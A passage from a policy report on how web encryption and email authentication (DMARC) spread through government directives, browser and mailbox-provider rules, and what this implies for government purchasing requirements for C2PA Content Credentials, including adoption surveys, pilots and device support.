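| August 2014 | Google starts to rank encrypted sites slightly higher in search results |
| June 2015 | The White House memorandum orders agencies to use HTTPS |
| December 2015 | Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate authority, begins offering free certificates to everyone |
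| December 2016 | The agencies' deadline |
| January 2017 | Chrome starts to label unencrypted pages "Not secure" if they ask for passwords or card numbers |
| July 2018 | Chrome applies the label to all unencrypted pages |

The card companies' rules came too early and covered too few sites to explain the rise. Ozment and Schechter noted that encryption had spread little beyond shops and banks by 2006. Google began favoring encrypted sites in its search rankings ten months before the federal memorandum, but it called this a very lightweight signal that affected fewer than 1% of searches at first.

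Let's Encrypt made web certificates free and automated the work of getting them. According to *Shedding Light on the Adoption of Let's Encrypt* (Manousis, Ragsdale and colleagues, 2016), a certificate had previously cost between $5 and $1,000 a year and required manual work. With Let's Encrypt, software on the site's own server proved that it controlled the domain, for example by placing a file where Let's Encrypt asked for it, and could then request and renew certificates without human help. By spring 2016 Let's Encrypt was issuing about 55,000 certificates a day. A Mozilla engineer who had worked on the project calculated that 90.4% of the domains using it had never had a web certificate before. Manousis and colleagues found that only about half of the domains with a Let's Encrypt certificate were using it, so the early totals overstate adoption, but almost all the domains that did use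 one were newly encrypted.

Chrome's label gave site owners a reason to adopt HTTPS by warning visitors when a page was unencrypted. The conference talk *Inside "MOAR TLS"* (Schechter, 2017) described a Google project to remove the obstacles to HTTPS one by one, and discussed why the label had taken years. (This is Emily Schechter, a Chrome product manager, not the Schechter who wrote with Ozment.) The Firefox figures suggest one reason. In January 2017 about half of all page loads were still unencrypted, and people soon learn to ignore a warning that appears on every other page. Chrome therefore began with the pages where the danger was greatest, and extended the label to the rest when roughly three quarters of page loads were encrypted. This fits the tipping model described earlier, in which the extra cost of penalising people who lack proof falls as fewer of them remain.

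The federal government may have contributed, since the fastest growth came in 2017, just after the agencies' deadline. But that growth also came soon after Let's Encrypt opened and Chrome introduced its label. Both affected every site owner directly, whereas an online shop gained nothing from encryption on irs.gov. *Measuring HTTPS adoption on the web* (Barnes, King and colleagues, 2017), a study based on data from Chrome and Firefox, lists outreach, developer tools and browser changes as the ways engineers had tried to spread HTTPS. Several of the researchers worked for browser makers and may have been most aware of their own efforts. Yet the Homeland Security directive also describes the standards it imposed as "widely adopted in industry", which means the government was following others.

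The directive's guidance encourages agencies to ask vendors for HSTS support and reports that some agencies had succeeded. Those vendors presumably sold the improved products to other customers too. Otherwise, there is little sign that the federal rule changed what private sites did, and its contribution to the rise in encryption on those sites was probably too small to measure.

### How a domain owner tells receivers to reject forgeries

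Email authentication resembles content authentication more closely than web encryption does, because the proof has to travel with a message and survive whatever happens in transit. Senders can write any address in an email's "From" line, so a fraudster's server can send a message that appears to come from refunds@irs.gov. The receiving mail server can use three standards to catch such a message.

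SPF, the Sender Policy Framework, lets a domain's owner list the servers that may send mail for it. The tax agency publishes its list in the domain name system, and the receiving server checks whether the sending server is on it. But SPF applies to a return address that readers never see. The fraudster can put his own domain there, publish an SPF list for it, and pass the check.

With DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM), an agency's mail server signs each message with a private key, and the agency publishes the matching public key. A valid signature proves that nobody has altered the message's text or "From" line since it was signed. When a message has no signature, the receiving server cannot determine whether the message is forged or the agency doesn't sign its mail.

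DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance) solves both problems. A message passes DMARC only if it passes SPF or DKIM for the domain shown in the "From" line. The fraudster's message fails because it passed SPF only for his own domain. The owner of irs.gov also publishes a policy for messages that fail, which asks the receiving server to handle them as usual ("none"), put them in the junk folder ("quarantine") or refuse them ("reject"). An agency choosing "reject" is like Alice saying "I sign everything", and the reader doesn't need to know what a signature is because the receiving server acts on the policy.

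Domain owners hesitate to choose "reject" because it can block their own legitimate mail. Most large companies use dozens of outside services to send messages in their name, and mail from any service the owner forgot to authorise will fail authentication. Patrick Peterson, the founder of the email security company Agari, said in eWeek's *US Gov't Outpacing Enterprises in Adopting DMARC Email Security Policy* (2018) that publishing a "none" policy takes five minutes and that moving to "reject" is the hard part.

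Before tightening a DMARC policy, domain owners can find out what would break by asking receiving servers for regular reports, usually daily, on which servers have sent mail in their name and whether it passed. The standard advice is to publish a policy of "none", read the reports, authorise any forgotten services and then tighten the policy. Owners seem to follow this advice. *From Matrix to Metrics* (Länge, Ballreich and colleagues, 2026) tracked 100,000 popular domains from April to December 2025. Of the domains that ended up with the strictest configuration after a change, about three quarters had moved there from a weaker policy with reporting, and 19% had started with no policy at all. A ministry that signed its videos could benefit from similar reports showing which platforms had broken its credentials.

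Even a strict DMARC policy protects only the exact domain, so a fraudster can register a similar name. If the owner applies "reject" to the main domain but "none" to its subdomains, the fraudster can also send mail from an invented subdomain. Genuine mail that passes through a mailing list often fails the checks, much as a cropped photograph no longer matches its credential.

DKIM has also helped counter the liar's dividend. In 2016 WikiLeaks published emails from the account of John Podesta, the chairman of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign, and some Democrats suggested that the emails had been doctored. Security researchers checked the DKIM signatures on individual messages and confirmed that nobody had altered them. Mail providers had signed the messages automatically, without any decision by the senders, before anyone had a reason to deny them.

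### The directive and the race to "reject"

The Homeland Security directive, BOD 18-01, took effect on 16 October 2017. It gave agencies 30 days to submit a plan, 90 days to publish at least a DMARC policy of "none" with reporting, and a year to reach "reject" on all their domains. Agencies had to report progress every month, and the department ran its own scans to check. It also asked to receive copies of their DMARC reports. The White House's DNSSEC order had set a deadline too, but regular monitoring began only after that deadline had passed. BOD 18-01 exempted national security systems and certain systems of the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies.

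Agencies had a practical reason to comply, because about one in eight emails from .gov domains was unauthorised when the department issued the directive, according to Proofpoint's *Federal DMARC Adoption Rates Increase Significantly to Address BOD 18-01 Deadline* (2018). Google, Yahoo and other large mailbox providers had helped to design DMARC and already acted on domain owners' policies, so an agency that set its policy to "reject" could expect immediate results.

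The security companies Agari, Proofpoint and Valimail each counted how many had done so. Agari's figures appear in Fortra's *Responding to BOD 18-01, agencies rally to complete the fastest sector-wide adoption* (2018), and Valimail's are in SecurityWeek's *Many Federal Agencies Fail to Meet DMARC Implementation Deadline* (2018). Proofpoint published its own figures.

| | Agari | Proofpoint | Valimail |
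|---|---|---|---|
| Domains examined | 1,144 | 1,311 | 1,315 |
| Any DMARC policy, October 2017 | 18% | 20% | – |
| Any DMARC policy, October 2018 | 85% | 74% | – |
| "Reject" policy, October 2018 | 74% | 62% | – |
| Full compliance, October 2018 | – | 60.5% | About 50% |

All three companies sold DMARC services and had an interest in publicising both the progress and the laggards. But anyone can look up the policies, so the companies could not easily have invented the results.

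The gap between Agari's and Proofpoint's percentages comes almost entirely from the total number of domains each company divided by, much as with the counts of signed .gov names. Agari's 85% is 977 domains and Proofpoint's 74% is about 970. For "reject", the counts are 851 and about 813. Proofpoint used the government's full list of civilian domains. Agari's list was shorter, although Agari warned that some of the domains without a policy might be ones that agencies had closed during the year.

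Agari's list also included organisations exempt from the directive. Its breakdown by agency shows 65 domains belonging to the Defense Department, the CIA, the NSA and other intelligence bodies, and none of those domains had reached "reject". Without them, Agari's figures rise to 90% with a policy and 79% at "reject". Proofpoint's compliance rate is slightly lower than its "reject" rate because the directive also required SPF. Valimail counted a week before the deadline, when some agencies were presumably still working to comply, but one week can hardly explain so large a difference.

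The percentages overstate how much real mail the directive protected. Of the domains that Valimail judged compliant, 63% did not send email, and its figures imply that only about 240 domains both complied and sent mail. A "reject" policy is still useful on a domain that sends no mail, because fraudsters can forge that domain as easily as any other, but the owner risks nothing by publishing the policy. Agari found that only 28 of the 278 domains with no policy or a "none" policy were inactive, so the owners of most of them had outside services to track down.

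Agencies still moved much faster than they had with DNSSEC. By Agari's count, the share with a DMARC policy rose from 18% to 34% in about a month and reached 47% in December 2017, before the deadline for "none". The share at "reject" rose from 15% in January 2018 to 52% in July and 74% in October. The share that hired an outside DMARC company rose from 7% to 21% over the same period. *The Coverage Gap* (Mellafe, 2026), a study of critical infrastructure in Chile, reports a rise among US agencies from about 14% to over 91% in 18 months and current adherence of over 99%.

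### What private companies did in 2018

The private sector was far behind. In July 2018, Peterson told eWeek that about a third of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, had a DMARC policy and only 5% had moved to "reject". Adoption was much lower among the million most popular domains. *Revisiting Email Spoofing Attacks* (2018) reports that in 2017, 4.6% of them had a valid DMARC record and 0.6% had a "reject" policy. A table of earlier surveys in *Lazy Gatekeepers* (2025) puts DMARC adoption at 0.5% in 2014, about 1% in 2015 and 5.1% in 2018.

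The best evidence of spillover that year comes from the largest companies. MediaPost's *D-markable* reports Valimail's finding that the share of the Fortune 500 and large American technology firms with a DMARC policy rose from 28% in 2017 to 50% in 2018. This is consistent with Agari's figure of one third in the middle of the year. Many of these companies deal with federal agencies, their security staff would have heard about the directive, and DMARC vendors were advertising the government's success.

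Other causes also contributed. More than a quarter of these companies had adopted DMARC by 2017, when the directive was new or did not yet exist. The FBI counted over $12 billion in losses from fraudulent business emails since 2013, enough reason for a finance department to ask for protection. The rise did not extend to ordinary domain owners. Adoption among the top million domains was 4.6% in 2017 and 5.1% in 2018, though the later survey may have come too soon to catch a delayed effect.

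The US agencies' example was not enough on its own to spread email authentication abroad either. Mellafe examined the 915 organisations that Chile designates as vital, including its banks, power companies and hospitals, and found faulty email authentication at 84% of them. Britain, the Netherlands and Denmark have done better, but they adopted rules or programmes of their own.

### Google, Yahoo and Microsoft set conditions

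In October 2023 Google announced requirements for "bulk senders", those who send more than 5,000 messages a day to Gmail addresses. From February 2024 they would have to authenticate their mail, let people unsubscribe in one click and keep spam complaints below a set rate. The announcement, *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* (Kumaran, 2023), included a statement of support from Yahoo, which imposed similar requirements at the same time.

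Under Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ*, a bulk sender must use both SPF and DKIM, and at least one of them must match the domain in the "From" line. The domain must also have a DMARC policy, though a policy of "none" is enough. Anyone who crosses the bulk-sender threshold on a single day counts as a bulk sender permanently. The rules cover mail to personal Gmail accounts but not to the accounts that Google sells to organisations.

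Google increased the penalties in stages. It first returned temporary errors for a small portion of non-compliant mail, then began gradually rejecting such mail in April 2024, according to HKCERT, Hong Kong's computer emergency response team. It tightened enforcement again in November 2025. Google may reject messages that fail authentication or send them to spam. The penalty for having no DMARC policy is milder. Google's list of consequences includes only the loss of help with delivery problems, although the same page has an error code for slowing down mail from domains without a policy.

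Yahoo also began gradually enforcing its rules in February 2024 but will not say how many messages make someone a bulk sender. Microsoft followed on 5 May 2025 with a threshold of 5,000 messages a day to its consumer service, Outlook.com. According to Microsoft's *Policies, Practices, and Guidelines*, mail that does not comply with its rules goes to the junk folder, and Microsoft may later reject it.

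None of the three required more than a "none" policy, which protects nobody until the domain owner tightens it. When a reader of Microsoft's *Strengthening Email Ecosystem*, the blog post announcing the rule, asked why, Microsoft replied that it wanted to move towards stricter authentication without major disruption. It had left out business customers for now because their mail takes complicated routes that can break DMARC. Another reader pointed out that senders have complicated routes too, and the company had given them very little time.

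### What the rules changed

DMARC adoption was already growing before the mailbox providers acted. APNIC's *The D(M)ARC side of the email reporting system* (2024) describes an academic scan of 280 million active domains in 2023 that found DMARC records on 5.4% of them, about 30% more than a year earlier. Any estimate of the providers' effect should compare later growth with this earlier rate.

Berezin (2026), in *Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail*, used ten years of daily records from OpenINTEL, a measurement project run by the University of Twente and two Dutch internet organisations. He found a visible jump in adoption after the 2024 rules. Red Sift, which sells DMARC services, followed 73 million domains and counted 2.32 million new DMARC records between 1 February and 18 December 2024, more than twice as many as in the same period of 2023. If adoption would otherwise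 have continued at the 2023 rate, the rules account for over half of the records added in the 2024 period.

Mailgun's survey report *The year of Yahooglesoft* gives some support to this reading. It found that 49.5% of senders who knew about the rules changed their email practices in response, and 79% of those updated their authentication, or about two in five of the senders who knew. Some respondents may have credited the rules with changes they had planned anyway, but few would have invented the connection. Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* reports the effect on messages rather than domains, citing Google's figure of 265 billion fewer unauthenticated messages to Gmail users in 2024, a fall of 65%.

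The newest surveys cover different sets of domains, and their results depend heavily on how popular those domains are. Besides the surveys by Berezin and by Länge and colleagues, there are two vendors' scans from 2026, DMARCguard's *Email Authentication 2026* and Chenard's *What 99,300 Domains Reveal About Email Authentication and DNS Resilience*.

| Source | Date | Domains | With a DMARC record | "Quarantine" or "reject" |
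|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Revisiting Email Spoofing Attacks* | 2017 | Top million | 4.6% | 0.6% ("reject" only) |
| APNIC | 2023 | 280 million | 5.4% | – |
| Länge and colleagues | April 2025 | Top 100,000 | 55.6% | 26% |
| Länge and colleagues | December 2025 | Top 100,000 | 58.4% | – |
| DMARCguard | February 2026 | 5.5 million | 30.4% | – |
| Berezin | July 2026 | Top million | 46% | 21.5% |
| Chenard | August 2026 | 99,300 of the top 100,000 | 58.1% | 37% |

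The last column gives the share of all domains, including those without a record. The 26% and 37% figures differ partly because Länge and colleagues count a domain as unprotected if its owner has left the subdomains open or applies the policy to only some of the mail.

Among the top million domains, the share with a DMARC record has increased about tenfold since 2017, but most owners have stopped at the minimum. Berezin found that the most common record, on 58,064 domains, contained only a "none" policy. Another 32,682 domains had the same text without the final semicolon. Together, these make up a fifth of all domains with a record. Because their records don't include an address for reports, the domain owners won't learn what they would have to fix before tightening the policy. Enforcement is not improving by itself either. The enforcing share of domains with a record fell by 0.44 percentage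 points in the 30 days before his July count.

Federal agencies had gone much further, because the directive named "reject" as the goal and set a date for it. By Proofpoint's count, 62% of federal domains rejected forgeries after one year. More than two years after the mailbox providers' rules, only about 21.5% of the top million domains use either "quarantine" or the stricter "reject". A platform that required Content Credentials but accepted any valid manifest could likewise end up with millions of files whose records contain little useful information.

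The largest companies are an exception. DMARCguard cites a 2025 count by another vendor, EasyDMARC, in which 93.8% of the Fortune 500 had a DMARC policy and 62.7% enforced it. In 2018, Agari reported that a third had a policy and 5% enforced it. These companies have security departments and well-known names that fraudsters like to impersonate, so they had more reason to enforce DMARC than the owner of a small website.

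### Why the mailbox providers acted

Google said it acted because many bulk senders did not secure their systems, which let attackers hide among them. In 2022 it had already begun to require some form of authentication on all mail to Gmail, and the number of unauthenticated messages that users received fell by 75%. dmarcian, a DMARC company, says that Google and Yahoo were responding to growing spam and phishing and wanted to keep their inboxes useful. Google did not mention the federal directive, which was six years old that month, in its announcement.

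Google had not followed the government's example with its own domain either. Federal agencies had to reach "reject" by October 2018, but gmail.com still had a "none" policy when Google announced its rules five years later. M3AAWG, an industry group that fights messaging abuse, reported that Google planned to move the domain to "quarantine" in 2024.

The mailbox providers had a reason to require authentication that the agencies lacked, because they pay to store and filter spam and may lose users who receive too much of it. They could also act alone. Gmail has about 2.5 billion users, so a retailer with Gmail customers has to comply with its rules, whatever other providers do. Like Chrome's developers, the mailbox providers waited until the penalty would fall on a minority, since by Google's account many bulk senders already met most of the requirements. Waiting spared them much of the harm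 of blocking honest senders, and requiring only a DMARC policy of "none" spared them most of the rest.

Nobody has measured how much of the private change the federal example explains, but the surveys allow a rough upper limit on its immediate effect. Among the largest companies, the share with a DMARC policy rose by about 66 percentage points from 2017 to 2025, and 22 of those came in 2018, the year of the directive. Fraud losses and the vendors' sales campaigns must have caused some of that year's growth, so the directive's immediate effect was less than about a third of the total. Among the top million domains, the half-point difference between the 2017 and 2018 surveys is about 1% of the growth since. The directive may also have had slower effects. Agencies' orders helped DMARC companies to grow, and the directive also applied to systems that contractors ran for agencies, so some mail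 services had to learn to authenticate properly and could then do so for all their customers. But the later growth follows the mailbox providers' dates much more closely than the government's.

Government purchasing could not easily have made Google and Microsoft act sooner. Agencies buy email services from both companies, but the rules that led private senders to authenticate their email cover free consumer accounts, not the business versions that agencies buy. The government is also not a customer of the social platforms that decide whether a photograph keeps its credentials.

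## What governments have done with content provenance

In October 2026 the British government began to attach Content Credentials to some of its online content. The US Defense Department has attached them to official photographs since 2024, and security agencies in four countries recommend them. But no government appears to require them in the cameras, phones or software it buys, so the idea that government purchasing could spread them has not been properly tested.

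| Date | Measure | Lever | Is it binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | US executive order on AI | Guidance on agencies' own content, then a possible purchasing requirement | Lapsed in January 2025 |
| December 2023 | US defence authorisation act for 2024 | Own-use mandate, as a pilot | Yes, until January 2027 |
| January 2025 | Guidance from American, British, Australian and Canadian security agencies | None | No |
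| July 2025 | US Defense Department instruction on public affairs | Own use | No |
| December 2025 | US Senate bill on defence media | A plan for own use and purchasing | Not passed |
| October 2026 | British trial | Own use | No |

### The American plan that lapsed

President Biden's executive order on AI, signed on 30 October 2023, came closest to a purchasing requirement. It gave the Commerce Department 240 days to report on ways to authenticate content, trace its origin and label AI output, and then 180 days to write guidance based on the report. The White House budget office, which had issued the DNSSEC and HTTPS orders, had a further 180 days to tell agencies how to label and authenticate the content they published. The council that writes the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for federal purchases, was then to consider amending it to take account of the guidance.

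Those deadlines add up to 600 days, so the last would have fallen in June 2025. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. NIST had published its technical overview in 2024, but agencies were still waiting for instructions, and there is no sign of a government-wide replacement. Even if the plan had stayed on schedule, it might not have affected suppliers, because the council only had to consider a change.

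The State Department led a separate task force on digital content transparency. An undated government statement, which the site Newswings reposted, called transparency measures for official content a pivotal part of the group's mission. The statement gave no deadline and named no standard.

### The Defense Department's photographs

The Defense Department's work on provenance survived the change of president because Congress had ordered it in a separate law. A section of the *FY2024 NDAA, Title XV, Subtitle C* (U.S. Congress, 2023), part of the annual act that authorises defence spending, required the Defense Media Activity to start a pilot within a year. This office runs the Defense Visual Information Distribution Service (DVIDS), an online library of military photographs and videos. It had to apply an open industry standard for provenance to newly released material and devise a way to measure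 whether this worked. It also had to examine whether to sign the department's historical pictures and set up a provenance course for public affairs staff.

By September 2024 the department had become the first federal agency to use Content Credentials, according to Adobe's *Authenticity in the age of AI* (2024). Visitors to DVIDS can click an icon on an image to see when and where it was taken. Adobe, which leads the campaign for the standard and sells software that supports it, mentioned only images, although the law also covers videos.

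The Defense Media Activity had to report to the congressional armed services committees by 1 January 2026 and recommend whether to make the pilot permanent. The law did not require the office to publish the report, so outsiders may never learn how many people clicked the icon or how often the credentials failed. The pilot ends on 1 January 2027.

After that date, the department's own policy will still encourage signing. The Department of Defense's *Public Affairs Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an instruction that took effect in July 2025, recommends durable Content Credentials on official imagery "to the extent possible", whether or not staff used AI to make it. Staff must label a photorealistic AI image as a photo illustration, and captions must disclose any change that goes beyond correcting a picture, but credentials are only "a good practice". The recommendation has no deadline,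 unlike the department's encryption policy of 2007.

The instruction also covers contracts for AI tools, but the terms it requires in them concern data protection. It cites the Trump administration's AI order as part of its authority and links to the security agencies' guidance on Content Credentials. So the new administration had no objection to the technology itself, at least in the Defense Department. Military training also covers provenance. In a 2025 course outline, the Defense Information School (DINFOS) expects students to learn to ensure the "veracity and provenance" of the content they create.

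Senators Gary Peters and Joni Ernst tried to take the work further with the U.S. Senate's *S. 3563* (2025), which they introduced on 18 December 2025. The bill would have required the department to produce a roadmap for adopting provenance standards by June 2026. The roadmap was to include "potential acquisition approaches", measures of effectiveness and an estimate of the resources needed each year. The department could have met this requirement without buying anything. By June 2026 the Senate had only referred the bill to the Armed Services Committee.

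That month the committee reported its defence authorisation bill for 2027, the U.S. Senate's *S. 4784* (2026). None of its section titles mentions the provenance of photographs or video. Several sections restrict what the department may buy, including cut flowers, as well as televisions and routers from Chinese-controlled companies. Congress is evidently willing to set purchasing rules but has not yet thought one worthwhile for provenance.

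### Advice from the security agencies

The January 2025 guidance from the NSA and its British, Canadian and Australian counterparts went to a much wider audience than the Defense Department's instruction, but it is not binding. The agencies write that it "only offers information and guidance", and that they want to raise awareness and help organisations get started.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), in its web edition of the guidance, tells organisations to begin by keeping metadata intact as files pass through their own systems and those of suppliers and subcontractors, and then to decide whether to sign images at capture, during editing or just before publication. The agencies accept that some organisations will be unable to buy signing cameras, and consider signing at a later stage a reasonable start. They also suggest keeping originals in read-only storage so that staff can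 match a copy that has lost its metadata with its source.

Several of the proposed uses fall within government. Police could sign crime scene photographs at the sensor, and national archives could sign scanned records. Satellite operators might be able to add signing to equipment already in orbit through a software update, which would let a state adopt provenance without waiting to replace its hardware. However, the signatures would mostly reach analysts and courts.

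Most federal agencies adopted DMARC only after the Homeland Security directive set deadlines and the department scanned for compliance. The four agencies have not yet gone as far as a directive on content provenance.

### Britain's trial

The Cabinet Office's communications service, Government Communications (2026), announced the British trial on 6 October in a notice headed *Content Credentials*. The service said it would test credentials on "some of our digital content" over the following few weeks. A credential would show who created the content, where they produced it and which tools they used. The service invited the public, journalists and fact-checkers to examine files with free tools such as Adobe's Inspect.

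To check a clip of a minister on a social network, a viewer has to know that the government has started signing its media, save the clip and upload it to Adobe's website. If the network has removed the metadata, Adobe's tool will find a credential only if the government also added a watermark or registered a fingerprint that the tool can look up. Government Communications does not mention either method. Journalists may go to this trouble for an important clip, but few other people will.

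The notice also leaves out which departments and accounts are taking part, whether they are signing photographs or videos, and roughly how many. It doesn't name the supplier, the authority that issues the certificates or the signer viewers should expect to see. It also doesn't explain how officials will judge the results or what they will do when the trial ends. Some of these gaps are normal for a short experiment. The lack of a list of accounts that sign their content matters more, because without it nobody can treat an unsigned government video as suspicious.

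Government Communications also slightly overpromises when it tells people they can verify that content has not "been changed in a misleading way". A credential can list the edits that supporting software recorded, but somebody still has to decide whether those edits mislead.

### Public broadcasters

Public broadcasters buy professional cameras and editing systems in quantity, and their news footage is more like the evidence politicians want to deny than a ministry's publicity is. Some acted on content provenance before their governments did. In 2024 the BBC introduced a feature on BBC News to show readers why images and video are genuine.

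On 13 October 2026 the Asia-Pacific Broadcasting Union held a summit on media provenance in Tokyo, with help from a foundation linked to the Japanese public broadcaster NHK. Speakers discussed the AI-made disinformation that Ukraine's public broadcaster faces during the war. In *ウクライナで拡散するAI偽情報* ("AI disinformation spreading in Ukraine"), an article for the Japanese site ITmedia, Nobuyoshi Kodera (2026) argues that AI video is now so hard to tell from real footage that the purpose of C2PA has shifted from exposing fakes, as people once hoped, to signing what is genuine, which countering the liar's dividend also requires.

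Kodera lists five jobs for broadcasters:

- Sign footage when the camera records it.
- Use the organisation's own identity to sign.
- Check what the content management system keeps.
- Write C2PA support into the requirements for equipment from vendors.
- Measure how many credentials survive the workflow.

The fourth is a purchasing requirement, which no government has imposed. It comes from one writer's summary of what the industry needs to do. By his account, broadcasters can't simply order the equipment because some of what they need doesn't yet support the credentials. The first camcorder to support C2PA, Sony's PXW-Z300, appeared only in 2025. Adobe Premiere can handle the credentials, but the specialised programs newsrooms use for fast editing cannot, and television stations' servers and encoders also need work. Still photography is further ahead, and stations already receive a growing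 number of signed pictures.

### How large a customer is the state?

There seems to be no published count of the phones and cameras that governments buy. A rough estimate for the United States is possible using round numbers, but these are all assumptions, so the conclusion is useful only if it holds even when they are far off.

Assume that Americans buy 125 million smartphones a year. Federal, state and local governments employ about 25 million people, including the armed forces, about 4 million of them at the federal level. If one in four of all these employees has an official phone and gets a new one every three years, governments buy 25 million × 0.25 ÷ 3, or about 2.1 million phones a year.

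The country has about 18,000 police agencies. If each owns ten cameras on average, and all other public bodies together own twice as many as the police, the public sector owns 540,000 cameras. Replacing them every five years would mean buying 108,000 a year, compared with assumed annual camera sales of 2 million, not counting phones.

Governments' share of editing software sales is harder to estimate. Public employees make up about 15% of American workers, so governments would buy about 15% of workplace licences if their staff used such software as much as other workers do. Advertising agencies, publishers and freelancers surely use it more, and hobbyists buy it too, so the true share is probably lower. Nagle cites a figure of up to 27%, but that is for software firms' revenue in general.

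| Product | Government purchases a year | US sales a year | Government share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phones, federal government only | 0.3 million | 125 million | 0.3% |
| Phones, all levels of government | 2.1 million | 125 million | 1.7% |
| Cameras, all levels of government | 0.11 million | 2 million | 5% |
| Photo and video editing software | – | – | Perhaps 5–15% |
| Police body cameras | – | – | Nearly all |

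The result for phones holds even under a generous assumption. If every public employee in the country had an official phone, including every teacher, governments would buy 6.7% of the phones sold, which is below the lower tipping point of 9% in the earlier example. A White House order would reach only federal purchases, about 1% of sales under the same assumption. Extending the rule to phones that federal contractors issue to their staff would raise the total to about 4%, if contractors employ a fifth of American workers and issue phones at the same rate as the government.

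The camera estimate is less certain. If the number of public cameras is off by a factor of two in either direction, the government's share is between about 3% and 11%, which includes the 9% tipping point. But camera makers may not need government orders to adopt the technology. By May 2024, before the Defense Department's first signed pictures were announced, Sony, Canon, Nikon, Fujifilm and Leica had all joined C2PA or its sister initiative. Adobe describes this as a commitment by more than 90% of digital camera makers. Joining is much easier than shipping cameras that sign by default, so a government order could still influence which models get the feature and how soon.

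A joint order by several governments would not change these percentages much, because each country would add its private buyers to the total as well as its officials. It could still help persuade a manufacturer that makes one model for the whole world and wants to be sure that the American, British and Japanese governments won't have different requirements.

### What a purchasing requirement would specify

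A serious requirement would cover every system that handles a picture between the camera and the public, and the buyer would test each one before paying.

| What the government buys | Requirement | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras, including body cameras | Sign every photo and video without staff changing a setting; keep the key in secure hardware | Use a camera exactly as delivered, then check the files with another company's tool |
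| Editing software | Keep the existing record and add an entry for each edit | Crop and caption a signed picture, then read its history |
| Websites and archives | Preserve the credential; store a read-only copy; add a watermark that leads back to it | Download a published picture, take a screenshot of it, and look up both |
| Signing certificates | Name the agency; come from an authority on C2PA's Trust List; renew automatically | Look for the agency's name in an outside tool; let a test certificate expire and see who gets the alert |

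The buyer should also allow for products that don't exist yet. The Defense Department's TPM rule made an exception where the technology was unavailable, and a similar clause would suit camcorders and newsroom editing software, few of which support the standard. An end date would make the exception more useful, because suppliers could plan for it.

C2PA's conformance programme gives buyers a definite standard to ask for. It separately tests products that sign content, products that check credentials, and certificate authorities. A product that hasn't passed may still work, but other products may not be able to read its credentials. Few products have passed so far, and by May 2026 more than 120 further companies had expressed interest in joining the programme. A government that required conformance immediately would exclude most suppliers and leave only a few to buy from. If it announced that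 it would require conformance in two years, companies would have a reason to join the programme or finish testing.

Signer identity needs the most care. By default, a camera's credential identifies the product, so a picture from a government press office could look much like one a hobbyist took with the same model. An agency certificate would show which agency the picture came from without naming the photographer. Soldiers, inspectors and undercover police may also need to hide where they took a picture. The standard can record redactions, so an agency could remove the location before publication and the picture's history would still show that something was removed.

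The buyer also needs a target for the whole chain, since small losses accumulate. Suppose a picture passes through four systems, for storage, editing, approval and publication, and each loses the credential on 10% of files. Only about 66% (0.9⁴) of the published pictures will still have one, even though each supplier could truthfully report a 90% success rate. Kodera's advice to measure how many credentials survive the whole workflow is therefore more useful than a separate guarantee from each vendor, although somebody still has to trace the losses to a particular system.

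Even a perfect contract of this kind would cover only the agency's own website. But governments also buy advertising from social platforms. A health ministry could refuse to place a video advertisement unless the platform preserved the video's credential and showed it to viewers. Google was already adding Content Credentials to its advertising systems in 2024, so the request would be plausible. However, the platform could comply only for paid advertisements and keep stripping credentials from ordinary users' posts.

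## Phones, platforms and provenance laws

A ministry can refuse to pay for an advertisement that loses its credential, but it has no such power over ordinary posts. A bystander's picture passes through a phone, perhaps an editing app, and then the platform's own software, which resizes it and controls what appears beside it. If any of these drops the credential, the viewer never sees it. Whether credentials reach viewers therefore depends mostly on a few phone makers and platforms, and increasingly on the laws that bind them.

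### Which devices sign

Google's Pixel 10 phones were the first to attach Content Credentials to every photo taken with their built-in camera app, according to *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust* (Lynch and Hanna, 2025). The owner doesn't have to switch anything on. The app earned Assurance Level 2, the highest security rating in C2PA's conformance programme. Anyone who opens such a photo in Google Photos can find a panel that shows which company signed the record and, according to Google's help page, the words "Media captured with a camera".

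Samsung's Galaxy S25 phones, released in early 2025, attach a credential when the owner edits a picture with Samsung's AI tools, but not when the owner takes one. PetaPixel criticized this choice in *Samsung’s Image Authenticity Approach is Backward and It’s AI’s Fault* (2025). Android Authority reported that Samsung expected to extend the feature to other phones with its newer software, again for a list of AI tools. The credentials help against deception by disclosing some AI edits, but they don't help someone whose genuine photograph a politician calls fake.

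| Device | What it signs | What the owner must do |
|---|---|---|
| Google Pixel 10 | Every photo from the built-in camera app | Nothing |
| Samsung Galaxy S25 | Only pictures made or edited with certain AI tools | Nothing |
| Apple iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max | Photos taken in Reference mode, under Apple's own scheme | Choose the mode before shooting |
| Supported Sony Alpha and Cinema Line cameras | Still photos, not video | Buy and install a yearly licence |
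| Nikon Z6 III | Nothing as of early 2026 | – |

Leica and Canon also sell cameras that can sign pictures. Sony charges $24.99 a year for a signing licence, according to its *Camera Authenticity Solution* page, current as of December 2026. Once the owner has installed the licence, the camera signs each picture automatically and records whether the subject was three-dimensional, which helps to expose a photograph of a screen. Licensing all 540,000 public-sector cameras in the earlier estimate would cost about $13.5 million a year if they were all Sony models that support signing. That is a small sum for a government, but it would cover only still photographs.

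Photographers can also get a report from Sony on an individual picture, and each report has its own web address. One report a month is free, and 30 cost $7.99. The address is ordinary text, so a photographer can paste it into a post without needing the platform to preserve any metadata. But viewers have to click on it to see the report.

Nikon's experience is a warning about signing keys. It added signing to the Z6 III in August 2025, then suspended the service after someone found a vulnerability, and all the certificates were revoked. Signing had not returned by early 2026, according to *C2PA Adoption in 2026 Hardware Platforms and Verification Reality* (2026), a blog post by the software company SoftwareSeni. Revocation was the right response, but it presumably left photographers without usable proof for pictures they had already signed. Anyone wanting to deny that one of those pictures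 was authentic could truthfully say that the camera's signatures had proved unreliable.

### Apple Reference Image

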